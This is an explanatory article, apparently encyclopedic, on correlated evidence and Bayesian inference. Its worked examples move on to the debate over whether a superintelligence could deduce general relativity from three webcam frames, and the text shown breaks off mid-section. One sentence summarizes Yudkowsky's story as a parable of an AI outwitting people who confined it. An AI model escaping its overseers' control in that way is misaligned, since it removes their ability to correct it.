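# Correlated Evidence and the Limits of Inference

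## How pieces of evidence combine

Correlated evidence is evidence whose pieces depend on one another, such as readings from one instrument, testimony from witnesses who have compared notes, or newspaper articles that reprint the same agency story. A hundred such observations usually support a weaker conclusion than a hundred independent ones, so anyone who treats them as independent ends up too confident. The subject belongs to probability theory, but it comes up wherever people draw conclusions from more than one observation, including in laboratories, clinics and courtrooms. It also comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence, most directly in a dispute over whether a superintelligence could infer the laws of physics from a few frames of video.

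Anyone who can state how two observations depend on each other can calculate exactly how much the second adds to the first. The second often adds less than it would alone, and sometimes it adds nothing. Occasionally it adds more, which is called synergy, because the observations together give information that they do not give separately.

### Odds, likelihood ratios and bits

A hypothesis is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this person has Marfan syndrome" (a genetic disease of connective tissue). Its prior odds are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, both assessed before the new observation. About one person in 15,000 has Marfan syndrome, so the prior odds for a random person are 1 to 14,999.

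An observation moves the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Orloff and Bloom (2014), in *Bayesian Updating*, a set of course notes from MIT, work through the Marfan case with figures whose accuracy they do not guarantee. Some 70% of people with the syndrome have at least one of its typical eye problems, such as a dislocated lens, against 7% of everyone else. The likelihood ratio is 0.70/0.07, or 10. Bayes' theorem then takes a very simple form:

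posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

An eye problem brings the odds of Marfan syndrome to about 1 to 1,500. Suppose the person can also wrap a hand around the other wrist so that the thumb covers the nail of the little finger. Doctors call this the wrist sign, and in the example 90% of people with Marfan syndrome have it, compared with 10% of others, for a ratio of 9. The odds rise to 9 × 10 × 1/14,999, or about 6 to 1,000. These are ninety times the starting odds, but the chance of having the disease is still only 0.6% because it is so rare.

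Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. A bit of evidence is a factor of two in the likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 2 to 1 is one bit, 4 to 1 is two bits and 16 to 1 is four. The eye problem provides about 3.3 bits of evidence. An observation that is more probable if the hypothesis is false counts as a negative number of bits.

Measuring evidence in bits makes it easy to calculate how much a conclusion needs. In *How Much Evidence Does It Take?* (Read the Sequences, 2007), Yudkowsky imagines a lottery with 131,115,985 possible tickets and a black box that always beeps for the winning ticket and beeps for a quarter of the losing ones. One beep multiplies the odds that a ticket is the winner by 4, which is two bits of evidence. A beep from a second box that errs independently of the first raises the factor to 16. Fourteen such boxes, all beeping, give 28 bits, which lifts a ticket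 from 1 in 131 million to odds of about 2 to 1 in its favor. This calculation assumes that the boxes err independently. If all fourteen share one circuit and always beep together, the other thirteen beeps add no evidence to the first, and the odds stay at 1 to about 33 million.

### Independence given the hypothesis

For two observations A and B, the ratio that belongs in Bayes' theorem is the ratio for the pair:

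P(A and B | H) / P(A and B | not H)

Here H is the hypothesis and the bar means "given". This fraction equals the product of the two separate likelihood ratios if the top splits into P(A | H) × P(B | H) and the bottom splits into P(A | not H) × P(B | not H). The property that makes them split is conditional independence. Two observations are conditionally independent when, once we fix the truth of the hypothesis, learning one does not change the probability of the other. The property has to hold twice, with the hypothesis true and with it false. (If it fails both times the two failures can cancel, but only by luck.)

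Turing's wartime paper *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), which editors typeset after its declassification, gives the example of a man who may have died of heart failure. The evidence includes the facts that he died in bed and that his bedroom was on the ground floor. The likelihood ratios for these two facts can be multiplied only if a ground-floor bedroom makes death in bed no more likely among men who die of heart failure, and the same is true among men who die of something else.

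Plain independence is a different property, and good evidence does not have it. Two good thermometers on the same porch agree all year round because both track the temperature. Someone who sees 30 degrees on the first will expect about 30 on the second, so the readings are not independent in the ordinary sense, but this is not a defect. In *What is Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) defines an event as evidence about something only if it happens differently depending on the state of that thing. Two instruments that both meet this definition will therefore agree more often than chance. Their agreement is a problem if it remains when we hold the temperature fixed. For example, if both thermometers hang in the same patch of afternoon sun and read three degrees high, the second repeats the first one's error.

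Orloff and Bloom illustrate the distinction with dice. A drawer holds five dice, with 4, 6, 8, 12 and 20 sides. Someone picks one at random and rolls it twice, getting a 7 and then an 11. The first roll doesn't change the probability of the second for anyone who knows which die was picked, but for an onlooker who doesn't know, the 7 raises the probability of an 11 from about 2.7% to about 3.7% because it rules out the two smallest dice.

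Suppose the hypothesis about a die from the same drawer is "this is the 20-sided die". Its negation is a mixture of the other four dice. Under that mixture, the rolls depend on each other, because the first roll changes which of the four is likely. The likelihood ratios for the separate rolls therefore can't be multiplied. The 7 alone has a ratio of 0.96 and the 11 alone has a ratio of 2.4, for a product of about 2.3, but the correct ratio for the pair is 1.44.

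Heckerman (2016), in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, illustrates the general point with an unidentified aircraft. Its speed, fuselage size and heat plume may well be conditionally independent given each type of aircraft, but then they will almost never be independent given "some other type". With more than two hypotheses, the safe procedure is to calculate the probability of all the evidence under each specific hypothesis before comparing the hypotheses.

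### One sensor, two readings

Suppose a sensor answers a yes-or-no question and is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. One yes has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1, which is two bits of evidence. The sensor then gives a second yes.

If the two readings err independently, two yeses have probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 when the hypothesis is true and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 when it is false. The ratio is 16 to 1, or four bits. If the second reading always copies the first, perhaps because the display has frozen, a second yes is certain after the first whether or not the hypothesis is true, so the ratio stays at 4 to 1, or two bits.

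Suppose the second reading has a 50% chance of copying the first and is otherwise a fresh measurement, with no way to tell which has happened. If the hypothesis is true, a second yes follows the first with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If it is false, the probability is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Two yeses therefore have probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 if the hypothesis is true and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 if it is false, a ratio of 6 to 1, or about 2.6 bits. The second reading adds about 0.6 of those bits, roughly 70% less than the two bits a fresh reading would have added.

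| How often the second reading copies the first | Probability of two yeses if true | Probability of two yeses if false | Likelihood ratio | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.64 | 0.04 | 16 to 1 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 0.656 | 0.056 | 11.7 to 1 | 3.6 |
| 25% | 0.68 | 0.08 | 8.5 to 1 | 3.1 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.12 | 6 to 1 | 2.6 |
| Always | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 to 1 | 2.0 |

Most of the damage is in the third column. As copying goes from never to always, the probability of two yeses for a true hypothesis rises by a quarter, while the probability for a false one rises fivefold. Two independent readings are strong evidence because they seldom make the same mistake together, and copying makes joint mistakes common. A little copying already does a good deal of harm: at a rate of 10%, almost half a bit is gone. (For averages of measurements, statisticians express this kind of loss as an effective number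 of observations, the number of independent ones that would give the same precision.)

When two pieces of evidence are dependent under only one hypothesis, the second can weaken the case that the first supports. Suppose two smoke alarms each go off in 80% of fires, independently of each other. When there is no fire, steam from the shower sets off both together 20% of the time, and nothing else sets off either. Learning that one alarm rang, without knowing about the other, multiplies the odds of fire by 0.80/0.20, or 4. Learning that both rang multiplies the original odds by only 0.64/0.20, or 3.2. The second alarm slightly lowers the odds of fire because steam always sets off both alarms, while a real fire sometimes misses one. Someone who checked only that the alarms were independent in fires would multiply 4 by 4 and get 16.

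### Where dependence comes from

Dependence that remains after we fix the truth of the hypothesis usually has one of these causes:

- A shared error is a mistake or disturbance that affects several observations at once. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy does so for the whole family, and JCGM (2008), the committee responsible for the international guide to measurement uncertainty, warns of the same effect when a laboratory takes two temperature corrections from one thermometer.
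- Observations close together in time catch the same passing conditions. Rain at noon and rain at five past are mostly one shower, and for repeated measurements of this sort Zhang (2006), in *Calculation of the uncertainty of the mean*, rejects the usual formula for the uncertainty of an average, which assumes independence.
- Several reports can go back to a common source. Heckerman's example is the Chernobyl disaster, where radio, television and newspapers all report thousands of deaths and a listener then learns that every report came from the same place.
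- Copying means that one observation reproduces another, wholly or in part, as when a pupil writes down a neighbor's answer.
- Shared training or method leads people to the same mistakes without any contact between them. Two doctors who learned from the same textbook may both overlook the same rare disease.

Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) point out in *The problem of dependency* that three sources who all report the same thing may have used the same evidence, talked to one another or come from the same background, and that the correlation between their reports looks alike in each case. How much to discount the reports can still depend on the cause. If two doctors conferred, it makes sense to ask what the second one thought before they talked. But if they read the same test result, asking about their conversation won't help, and the patient needs another test.

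### Why people assume independence anyway

Much practical work treats observations as independent, mainly because the alternative requires too many probabilities. Fully describing how n yes-or-no variables are related takes a probability for each of the 2ⁿ combinations of answers, or 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, since the last follows from the rest. Ten variables take 1,023 numbers, and thirty take more than a billion. Koller and Friedman, in *The Bayesian Network Representation*, a chapter of their textbook on probabilistic models, consider such a table unmanageable because it takes too much computing and storage, no expert could fill it in, and no realistic amount of data would be enough to estimate the numbers reliably.

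Conditional independence reduces the number of probabilities a model needs. The simplest model that uses it, called naive Bayes or idiot Bayes, treats all the symptoms of a disease as conditionally independent given whether the patient has the disease. For one disease and twenty symptoms, it needs 41 numbers, while the full table needs 2,097,151. They are also numbers a doctor may know, such as how often pneumonia causes a high fever. Early diagnostic programs worked this way, and according to Koller and Friedman, some outperformed expert physicians. Their weakness was double counting, which means treating repeated information as new. For example, high blood pressure and obesity both point to heart disease, but they tend to occur in the same people, and the model multiplies in a full ratio for each.

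Turing knowingly accepted a similar trade-off in breaking a Vigenère cipher, in which each letter of the key sets how far to shift certain letters of the message. To find one letter of the key, he scored every candidate by adding up one small number for each of those letters in the coded text. His unit, the deciban, is about a third of a bit. He wrote that treating two such letters as independent "is not quite correct, but is a useful approximation". As with the drawer of dice, the error arises because "the key letter is not B" is a mixture of 25 other possibilities, and the first letter of text changes their weights. The approximation let him do the calculation very quickly by hand, with a table of scores.

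In the mid-1970s Shortliffe and Buchanan tried to do without the assumption of conditional independence. They built MYCIN, a program for diagnosing meningitis and blood infections, and gave its rules "certainty factors" in place of probabilities. When two rules support the same conclusion with factors of 0.5 and 0.9, the program combines them as 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. Heckerman later proved that a positive certainty factor equals (λ − 1)/λ, where λ is a likelihood ratio. Factors of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.95 therefore correspond to likelihood ratios of 2, 10 and 20, so combining the factors is equivalent to multiplying the ratios. This requires conditional independence given each hypothesis and also given its negation, which is a stronger assumption than naive Bayes makes.

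The Bayesian network eventually displaced both approaches. It is a diagram with an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another. Pilditch and colleagues describe it as the turning point for Bayesian methods in practice, because it lets the modeler leave out absent dependences and keep the ones that matter. Someone still has to know which dependences matter and quantify them.

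## The claim about three video frames and the objection from correlated data

An ideal reasoner is an imagined agent that updates by Bayes' theorem without error or limits on computation. It would never have to assume independence for convenience, because it could calculate the probability of all its evidence together under every hypothesis. Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) includes an argument about how far such an agent could get on very little evidence. Yudkowsky claims that it would be considering Einstein's general theory of relativity by the third frame of a webcam video of a falling apple. Fifteen years later, a physicist objected that, among other problems, this kind of claim doesn't account for how much of a video is repeated. The two writers and their commenters were often arguing about different things.

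### The message from the stars

In the story, the average person has an IQ of 140 on today's scale, and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one per second, each growing brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256. Astronomers read the changes as a string of binary digits. The changes stop after about a month and a half, when the string is 4,194,304 digits long.

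The first 96 digits are enough to show that the senders haven't compressed the message. When analysts divide the digits into groups of 32, the second group differs from the first in only 7 places. Two random groups would differ in about 16 places, and in 7 or fewer only about once in a thousand tries. After about five hours, at digit 16,385, the message starts to repeat itself approximately. This is exactly 512 groups after the start, which suggests a picture with rows 512 cells wide, and the finished message has 256 such rows. The analysts work out how each run of eight digits encodes a number by choosing the encoding that makes neighboring cells most alike.

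After years of work, two theories remain. One treats the picture as a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other as a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to fixed rules. To guard against theories that merely fit the details, researchers show gifted students only the first 32 rows and test how well the students' ideas predict the other 224. Ten years later a second picture arrives, and its first 128 digits already favor the five-dimensional theory because they fit small movements of the objects. The third picture, after another decade, shows how the movements change and leads to a major revision of the physics. The fourth adds little, and the next three look almost exactly as the physicists expect.

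The story then becomes a parable about AI. The senders turn out to be slow, rather dim beings who run humanity's universe as a simulation, and humanity outwits them as an AI might outwit people who thought they had confined it. The argument about evidence doesn't depend on this part.

### What Yudkowsky claims and what he grants

Yudkowsky draws the moral that even Einstein came nowhere near an efficient use of what he saw. If a superintelligence that reasoned by Bayes' theorem watched an apple fall through a webcam, he writes, it would have general relativity "under direct consideration" by frame three. A single frame might even be enough, if it showed a bent blade of grass. He allows that Newton's mechanics might still rank higher, and he gives no calculation. The number three presumably reflects the fact that one frame shows a position, two give a speed and three give an acceleration.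 (Testing whether the acceleration is constant takes a fourth, since any three positions fit some constant acceleration.)

Yudkowsky expects the objection that a finite amount of data limits what anyone can deduce, and he agrees that it does. A reasoner cannot expect a new binary digit to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. An unlikely value can eliminate far more, but it seldom occurs. If the reasoner gives one value a 1% chance, seeing it eliminates 99% of the probability and seeing the other value eliminates 1%, so the expected loss is only about 2%. Yudkowsky also grants that a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed form, and that a digit carries no information about a quantity if the two are uncorrelated across all the worlds the reasoner thinks possible.

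Even within these limits, the message could rule out a great many hypotheses. If every digit in the story halved the possibilities, the message could single out one hypothesis among 2 to the power of 4,194,304, a number more than 1.2 million digits long. Finding the winning ticket in the lottery described earlier takes about 27 halvings. The message is redundant, so its real capacity must be much lower, though Yudkowsky doesn't estimate it. He argues that a bound can still be very high, and compares it to the power of a supernova, which is bounded but far too great for a flame-retardant suit to protect anyone.

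His standard for the upper limit is Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that weights every computable hypothesis by its simplicity and updates on all the data. Each hypothesis is a computer program, and its starting weight halves with every extra binary digit in its length. A hypothesis that takes 100 more digits to write than its rival starts out 2¹⁰⁰ times less probable, and it needs 100 more bits of evidence to become equally probable. As data come in, programs that predicted something else are eliminated, and the rest keep their relative weights. The method is uncomputable because no general procedure can determine which programs will ever produce an output.

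By this standard, a digit gives information about any feature of the world with which it correlates, however faintly. Yudkowsky places his fictional physicists far below the limit. He would also bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence will come close to it.

### Diminishing returns

titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). He takes the claim to be that three frames of the apple would make Newtonian gravity highly probable, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would give general relativity a decently high probability. Merely writing down the equations doesn't count for him, since a monkey at a typewriter could do that. His reading is stronger than Yudkowsky's words, which only have relativity under consideration. Other readers took the claim to be weaker. The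 summary in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message* (2012), a repost for discussion, mentions only principles on the order of Galilean gravity, which means constant acceleration.

titotal grants the AI a good deal. He assumes that it can turn the file into images, and he accepts that the first image rules out an enormous number of possible worlds. In a second image the apple may have turned slightly. The AI could notice that patterns near the middle of the red patch moved further than those near the edge, that some patterns vanished on one side while new ones appeared on the other, and that nothing outside the patch behaved this way. It could then guess that the patch is a solid object in three dimensions. A third image introduces acceleration.

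His objection from correlated data is that the returns diminish fast after that. Once the AI is confident that the apple falls with constant acceleration, it learns little new from frame 21 and even less from frame 2,001. In titotal's words, talk about the upper limits of Solomonoff induction "misleads how correlated information is in practice".

An uncompressed webcam image of 640 by 480 pixels, with eight bits for each of three colors, takes up 7.4 million bits, so three frames take up about 22 million. Most of these bits are predictable from the others: the pixel next to a red one is usually red, the wall behind the apple hasn't changed since the last frame, and the apple is roughly where its earlier path would put it. Specifying the apple's position to the nearest pixel takes about 18 bits, or 55 for all three frames. A careful analyst could locate it somewhat more precisely by using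 the blur at its edges, but 22 million is 400,000 times 55, and the added precision wouldn't close that gap. Nearly all of the 22 million bits are irrelevant to the narrow question of how this apple falls.

The objection has a weakness as a criticism of the story, though, because returns diminish there too. In the comments under *That Alien Message*, one reader complained that Yudkowsky treats pieces of information as independent when most of them depend on each other. Another replied that the story already assumes redundancy, since the civilization learns almost nothing new from the fourth picture onward. The reply seems right about the story, but it doesn't support the claim about the apple. An author can invent a universe whose physics can be inferred from three pictures, whereas whether relativity can be inferred from three pictures of a real apple depends on how real apples and cameras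 work.

### Correlated data and irrelevant data

titotal's most vivid example is about a different problem. In a pitch-black room with the lens cap on, he writes, a 400-megapixel camera won't provide much more information than the toy camera for a Game Boy, an old handheld console. It is tempting to put this down to correlation, because every pixel is black and so repeats its neighbor. But suppose that the sensor is noisy and each pixel flickers at random, independently of all the others. Now there is no correlation between the pixels and no way to compress the picture, and it still contains nothing about the room. The pixels are irrelevant.

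Likelihood ratios distinguish irrelevant observations from redundant ones. An irrelevant observation has a ratio of 1 to 1 even when it is the only evidence anyone has. The picture taken with the lens cap on, for example, would be useless to anyone who wanted to know about the room. A redundant observation may have a large ratio by itself, and that ratio falls toward 1 to 1 only for someone who already has the observations it repeats. Frames 19 to 21 of the falling apple would be about as useful as the first three to a viewer who hadn't seen the earlier frames.

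People confusingly use "correlation" to describe both redundant data, which are too correlated with one another, and irrelevant data, which are uncorrelated with the thing in question. An early commenter under *That Alien Message* cited "uncorrelation" in objecting that an AI could not deduce human psychology from a video of a falling rock, since the video was equally likely to come from any number of alien species. Someone else replied by listing things the rock might reveal, including the strength of gravity, the density of the air and the colors that the camera's makers can see. Years later another reader doubted some of the list, because a camera that records only three colors discards the spectrum of the light and a short video may be too coarse to show air resistance. The original objector answered that even the full list would fit a wide range of psychologies.

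*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023), a post by a pseudonymous computer scientist, gives a simpler example of missing information. Someone with three siblings says that the first is male and the second is female. No superintelligence could tell from this whether the third is male or female.

### Two apples side by side

The pull between small objects is almost as hard to find in a video. According to Newton's law all masses attract one another, but two apples that fall side by side on camera just fall in parallel. titotal asks how strongly they attract each other if each has a mass of 0.1 kg and they are half a meter apart. With the gravitational constant G at 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in standard units, the calculation is:

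force = G × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

acceleration = force / 0.1 ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ meters per second squared

titotal gives 2 × 10⁻¹² for both. He appears to have forgotten to divide the force by the mass of the apple, so his acceleration is more than ten times too small. Two of his other figures have the same error. Alone in empty space, the apples would collide after about 30 hours (he gives five days), and in the first ten seconds each would move about 1.3 nanometers (he gives a tenth of a nanometer).

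The correction doesn't help the AI. If one pixel covers a millimeter, 1.3 nanometers is about a millionth of a pixel. No falling apple stays in a webcam's view for the ten seconds it would take to move even that far toward the other. In three frames at 30 frames per second, each apple would move toward the other by less than a thousandth of the width of an atom, so the video would look the same whether or not apples attract each other.

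### Uncontrolled variables and rival theories

titotal thinks that even an AI with a vast number of videos would fail to average away the noise and find the pull between the apples. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, some seven billion times the force between the apples. If the wind blew in a random direction each time, its effect would shrink in the average. But two apples side by side also change the flow of air between them, which might draw them together slightly in every video. More videos would then give the AI a more precise estimate that still included this shared error.

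Removing such an error takes an experiment. In the 1790s Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls, the larger ones weighing about 160 kg. He used a torsion balance, a rod hung from a thin wire that twists under tiny forces, and enclosed the apparatus to keep out drafts. titotal argues that nobody makes a measurement like this by accident.

A webcam records the apple's downward fall, but many theories explain it. The camera could be on a spaceship accelerating upward. The ground could exert a constant force on everything, or objects could simply accelerate when nothing stops them. Newton's explanation needs an object outside the picture with 25 orders of magnitude more mass than the apple and a center millions of meters away. titotal thinks this counts heavily against it. Some of his readers disagreed, arguing that anyone who thinks of attraction between masses will soon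 imagine planets.

The form of the law is just as uncertain. As an apple falls one meter near the Earth's surface, its acceleration increases by about 3 parts in 10 million if gravity weakens with the square of distance, and by about 5 parts in 10 million if it weakens with the cube. No webcam could measure the difference. The classic evidence for Einstein's theory over Newton's comes from astronomy. Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts (titotal gives 38, an older estimate), and starlight bends by 1.75 seconds of arc as it grazes the Sun.

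The spaceship example supports a weak reading of Yudkowsky's claim. Einstein developed general relativity from the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same effects within a small region. A very able reasoner who noticed the ambiguity in the video might well think of general relativity, but the frames would give no reason to believe it over the alternatives.

Near the end of his post, titotal reveals that the two pictures he discusses are computer graphics. The apple comes from an animated video and the grass from a project in Blender, a modeling program, and neither uses Newton's gravity or Einstein's. Some readers had argued that a purely Newtonian world could not support the chemistry of apples and grass, so an apple's existence alone would favor modern physics. The fake apple is a fair answer to that argument, although others pointed out that somebody in a physical world had to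 make it and decide to show it.

Correlation between frames contributes little to the problem of rival theories. A thousand independent videos from a thousand gardens would remove most of the repetition, but the spaceship, constant-force and inverse-cube theories would all fit them as well as they fit the three frames.

### The most that anyone could infer

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* accepts most of titotal's case and generalizes it. Any set of data has a "maximum inference", the most that anyone could conclude from it with unlimited intelligence and time. The author argues that gravity is beyond the maximum inference from a few pictures of an apple, because the pictures don't contain the information needed to infer it.

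The post then adds a separate limit on computation. Even if the pictures did contain enough information to discover gravity, the author doubts that any superintelligence could make the inference. The post compares this to a salesman looking for the shortest route through a list of cities. The map contains the answer, but 200 cities allow about 10³⁷² routes, and no computer could check them all before the end of the universe. This example is weaker than it looks, since mathematicians have found exact shortest routes through tens of thousands of cities without checking every route. But the two limits are still distinct, because repetition in data reduces how much can be inferred from it but doesn't determine how much computation the inference takes.

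According to the post, a reasoner can skip steps only by reusing knowledge it already has, including built-in assumptions, so no agent can be superintelligent and know nothing. This limits what *That Alien Message* can show. As several commenters remarked under the story, its scientists could compare the message with their own world and thousands of years of science, so the four million digits were never their only data.

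The author also concluded in 2023 that it was more or less inevitable that language models needed terabytes of text, and that reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, had not succeeded as hoped. Developers have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning, so the second conclusion is out of date. One reader objected at the time that the human genome is less than a gigabyte, which leaves little room for inherited knowledge. Another cited AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess and go at a superhuman level from the rules alone. AlphaZero doesn't break the limit on inference, however, because the rules of chess determine which moves are best. The program had all the information from the start and only had to do the computing.

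### What correlations reveal

Several defenders of the three-frame claim argued that a reasoner would use correlations to make sense of an unfamiliar file, as the analysts in the story do to find the width of the picture. Zenil, Abrahão and Ozelim (2024), in *Non-Random Data Encodes Its Geometric and Topological Dimensions*, turned the idea into a general method for messages from unknown senders. They arrange the string of digits in many possible shapes and estimate the complexity of each arrangement, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that would produce it. In the right shape, related values line up, so the estimate drops. When they applied the method to a three-dimensional scan of a knee, sent as a single line of digits, the estimates showed spikes at 64, 128 and 192, which are multiples of the scan's original width.

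The method needs redundancy. A fully compressed message looks like a series of coin tosses to a receiver who doesn't know the code, so Zenil and colleagues recommend against compressing a message to strangers. Repetition makes a file's size a poor measure of how much information it contains, but it also makes that information easier to extract.

A contest in 2022 tested how well people can do this. The organizer, inspired by Yudkowsky's story, published a file without revealing its origin and gave readers two weeks to explain it. *alien message contest solution* reports that they needed two days. The file was produced by a simple rule that took pairs of numbers from a queue and put new ones at the back, and readers found the rule by noticing numerical relationships in the data. The organizer took this as evidence of the power of intelligence but thought the puzzle was too easy, because the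 numbers were in a standard computer format and the file contained every step of the process. A video of an apple gives viewers much less to work with, since it records a tiny part of a very large system.

Finding the shape of the grid also doesn't show that the picture depicts a solid world. One commenter argued that a patient alien with a computer would discover this by trying out descriptions. A red sphere under a lamp takes only a few numbers to describe because its shading follows from the lamp's position, while a flat red disk needs a separate, much longer description of its shading. Anyone who prefers short descriptions should therefore prefer the sphere. Critics replied that only someone who already knew the answer would think of trying spheres and lamps. They also distinguished structure from meaning, since an analyst may discover that four bytes change slowly without knowing whether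 they record a temperature or a distance.

The argument about the sphere seems sound for scenes as simple as this one, but it concerns only their geometry, which is not enough to infer the laws of physics.

### The length of a theory

The commenters who came closest to a calculation compared the length of a physical theory with the amount of data in images. One guessed that general relativity or quantum field theory would fit into less than a kilobyte of code (about 8,000 bits), while images could provide a couple of megabytes (about 16 million bits). If so, there would be about 2,000 times as much data as necessary.

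This comparison treats the size of the file as the amount of evidence, which is just what titotal warned against. Under Solomonoff induction, the odds between two theories that each make definite predictions about probabilities are:

odds of A against B = 2^(length of B − length of A) × likelihood ratio

Here the lengths are in binary digits and the likelihood ratio is for all the data together. If both theories predict the same pixels, the ratio is 1 to 1 however many megabytes the pictures take up, and only the lengths matter. If relativity takes 500 more digits to write down than a rule that things fall with constant acceleration, it starts at odds of about 1 to 10¹⁵⁰, and frames that both theories predict equally well don't change those odds.

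Much of the discussion was therefore about how long the theories are. One commenter suggested that relativity might be about as simple as Newton's gravity, or simpler, to a mind fluent in the mathematics of curved space, since its central equation fits on one line. titotal answered that the equation gets complicated once someone expands its terms, and that a programmer who wanted to simulate a falling apple would use neither theory, only a constant acceleration. The commenter thought this confused theories that are short to state with theories that are easy to run. That is a fair distinction, although a Solomonoff program has to output the actual pixels, and the code for that adds to its length even if its running time doesn't count. titotal conceded that relativity could be the simplest theory for someone who knew what Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism, and the commenter declined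 to defend the three-frame claim.

A theory of physics predicts pixels only when combined with a description of the camera, including where it is, what is in front of it and how it turns light into numbers. Participants called these additions bridge rules. One argued that the bridge rules are much more complex than the laws of physics, so an ideal reasoner would put most of its trust in programs with stranger physics and simpler bridge rules. Another guessed that a megabyte would cover the rules and that a gigabyte of video would plausibly be enough to find the laws. Even on that guess, the rules alone would use up half of the two megabytes of images, before any allowance for redundancy.

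### What is in dispute

Nobody in these discussions denies that repeated data carry less information than fresh data. An ideal reasoner accounts for this by changing its odds very little when a frame only repeats what earlier frames showed. Correlation limits what the reasoner can learn but never makes it double count. The objection applies to people who estimate the reasoner's abilities by counting frames, pixels or megabytes.

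Part of the remaining disagreement is about what "consideration" means. Solomonoff induction includes every computable hypothesis from the beginning, so a computable version of relativity is under consideration before the first frame arrives, regardless of what the frames of the apple show. The claim is more interesting for a machine with finite resources, which has to choose which hypotheses to examine. But whether it is true then depends on how the machine chooses, which Yudkowsky doesn't specify.

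The remaining question is how much a short video contains about the laws of physics once the repetition is removed. On the apple's motion, titotal has the stronger argument, because a few dozen bits about its position can't distinguish relativity from a constant downward acceleration. The light in the picture is harder to judge. Some commenters hoped to work out the spectrum of sunlight from the colored fringes that a lens produces, and to move from there toward quantum theory, but titotal doubted that anyone could reconstruct a spectrum from three color channels. None of them calculated how many bits the light would provide.

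## How much information overlapping observations carry

Calculating how many bits the light in a video provides requires a measure of information that accounts for overlap between observations. Mutual information, from information theory, is such a measure. It is an average over everything a reasoner might observe, whereas bits of evidence describe one particular observation.

### Entropy and mutual information

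Entropy is the amount of uncertainty about a quantity, in bits. An outcome with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p), so an outcome with a 50% chance has a surprise of one bit and an outcome with a chance of one in eight has three. Entropy is the average surprise:

entropy(X) = sum over all outcomes x of p(x) × log₂(1/p(x))

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 80% of the time has 0.72 bits, and a two-headed coin has none. The winning ticket in the lottery described earlier has about 27 bits.

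The mutual information between a hypothesis H and an observation E is the average amount by which seeing E reduces the entropy of H:

I(H; E) = entropy(H) − entropy(H | E)

The last term is the average entropy of H that remains after the observation. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only if H and E are independent.

Suppose a hypothesis starts with a probability of 50% and is tested with the sensor that is right 80% of the time. Either reading raises the probability of one answer to 80%, which reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.72 bits. The mutual information is therefore 0.28 bits, even though a single yes is two bits of evidence. It is lower because it accounts for the fifth of readings that are wrong.

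A particular observation can even increase uncertainty. In the Marfan syndrome example, finding an eye problem raises the probability of the disease from 1 in 15,000 to about 1 in 1,500, which increases the entropy of the diagnosis nearly eightfold. Most people have no eye problem, however, and on average the examination removes about 12% of the original uncertainty.

### A ledger for observations

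The chain rule says how to add up information from several observations:

I(H; E₁, …, Eₙ) = I(H; E₁) + I(H; E₂ | E₁) + … + I(H; Eₙ | E₁, …, Eₙ₋₁)

Each observation contributes only the information that earlier ones did not provide. The sensor's first reading provides 0.28 bits. A second reading adds 0.18 bits if it is taken independently, 0.06 bits if it has a 50% chance of copying the first, and nothing if it always copies the first.

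Even a fresh reading adds less information than the first one. The two readings are conditionally independent, so their likelihood ratios still multiply in full. But a yes-or-no question that starts at even odds has only one bit of uncertainty to remove, so the total can never exceed one bit. A third fresh reading adds 0.13 bits.

The order in which observations are counted affects how much information is credited to each, but not the total. If two newspapers print the same agency story, whichever is counted first gets all the credit.

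### The compression ceiling

Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals the entropy of the data minus the entropy that would remain if someone knew whether the hypothesis was true. The remaining entropy can't be negative. All the observations together therefore provide no more information about any hypothesis than their own joint entropy:

I(H; E₁, …, Eₙ) ≤ entropy(E₁, …, Eₙ)

This joint entropy can be far below the size of the file. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that entropy is a lower limit on the average length of any code that conveys the data. If lossless compression shortens a certain kind of file to a million bits on average, the entropy is therefore at most a million bits. Ordinary video formats don't provide this limit because they discard detail. Yudkowsky makes the same point informally when he concedes that a redundant message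 carries no more information than its compressed form.

If each pixel in a million-pixel black-and-white picture has a 99% chance of matching the one before it, each new pixel adds only 0.08 bits of entropy. The raw file has a million binary digits, but the whole picture has an entropy of about 81,000 bits, or 8% of the raw size. On average, the picture can't provide more information than that about any hypothesis.

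The ceiling may be far above the actual information. The flickering pixels behind the lens cap give no information about the room, yet their ceiling is the full size of the file. The entropy of the hypothesis sets another limit, because observations can't remove more uncertainty than there is, so even a terabyte of video provides at most one bit about a yes-or-no question.

### The bottleneck ceiling

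A second ceiling applies when every observation reaches the hypothesis through one intermediate thing, Z. Once Z is known, the observations then say nothing further about H, and:

I(H; E₁, …, Eₙ) ≤ I(H; Z)

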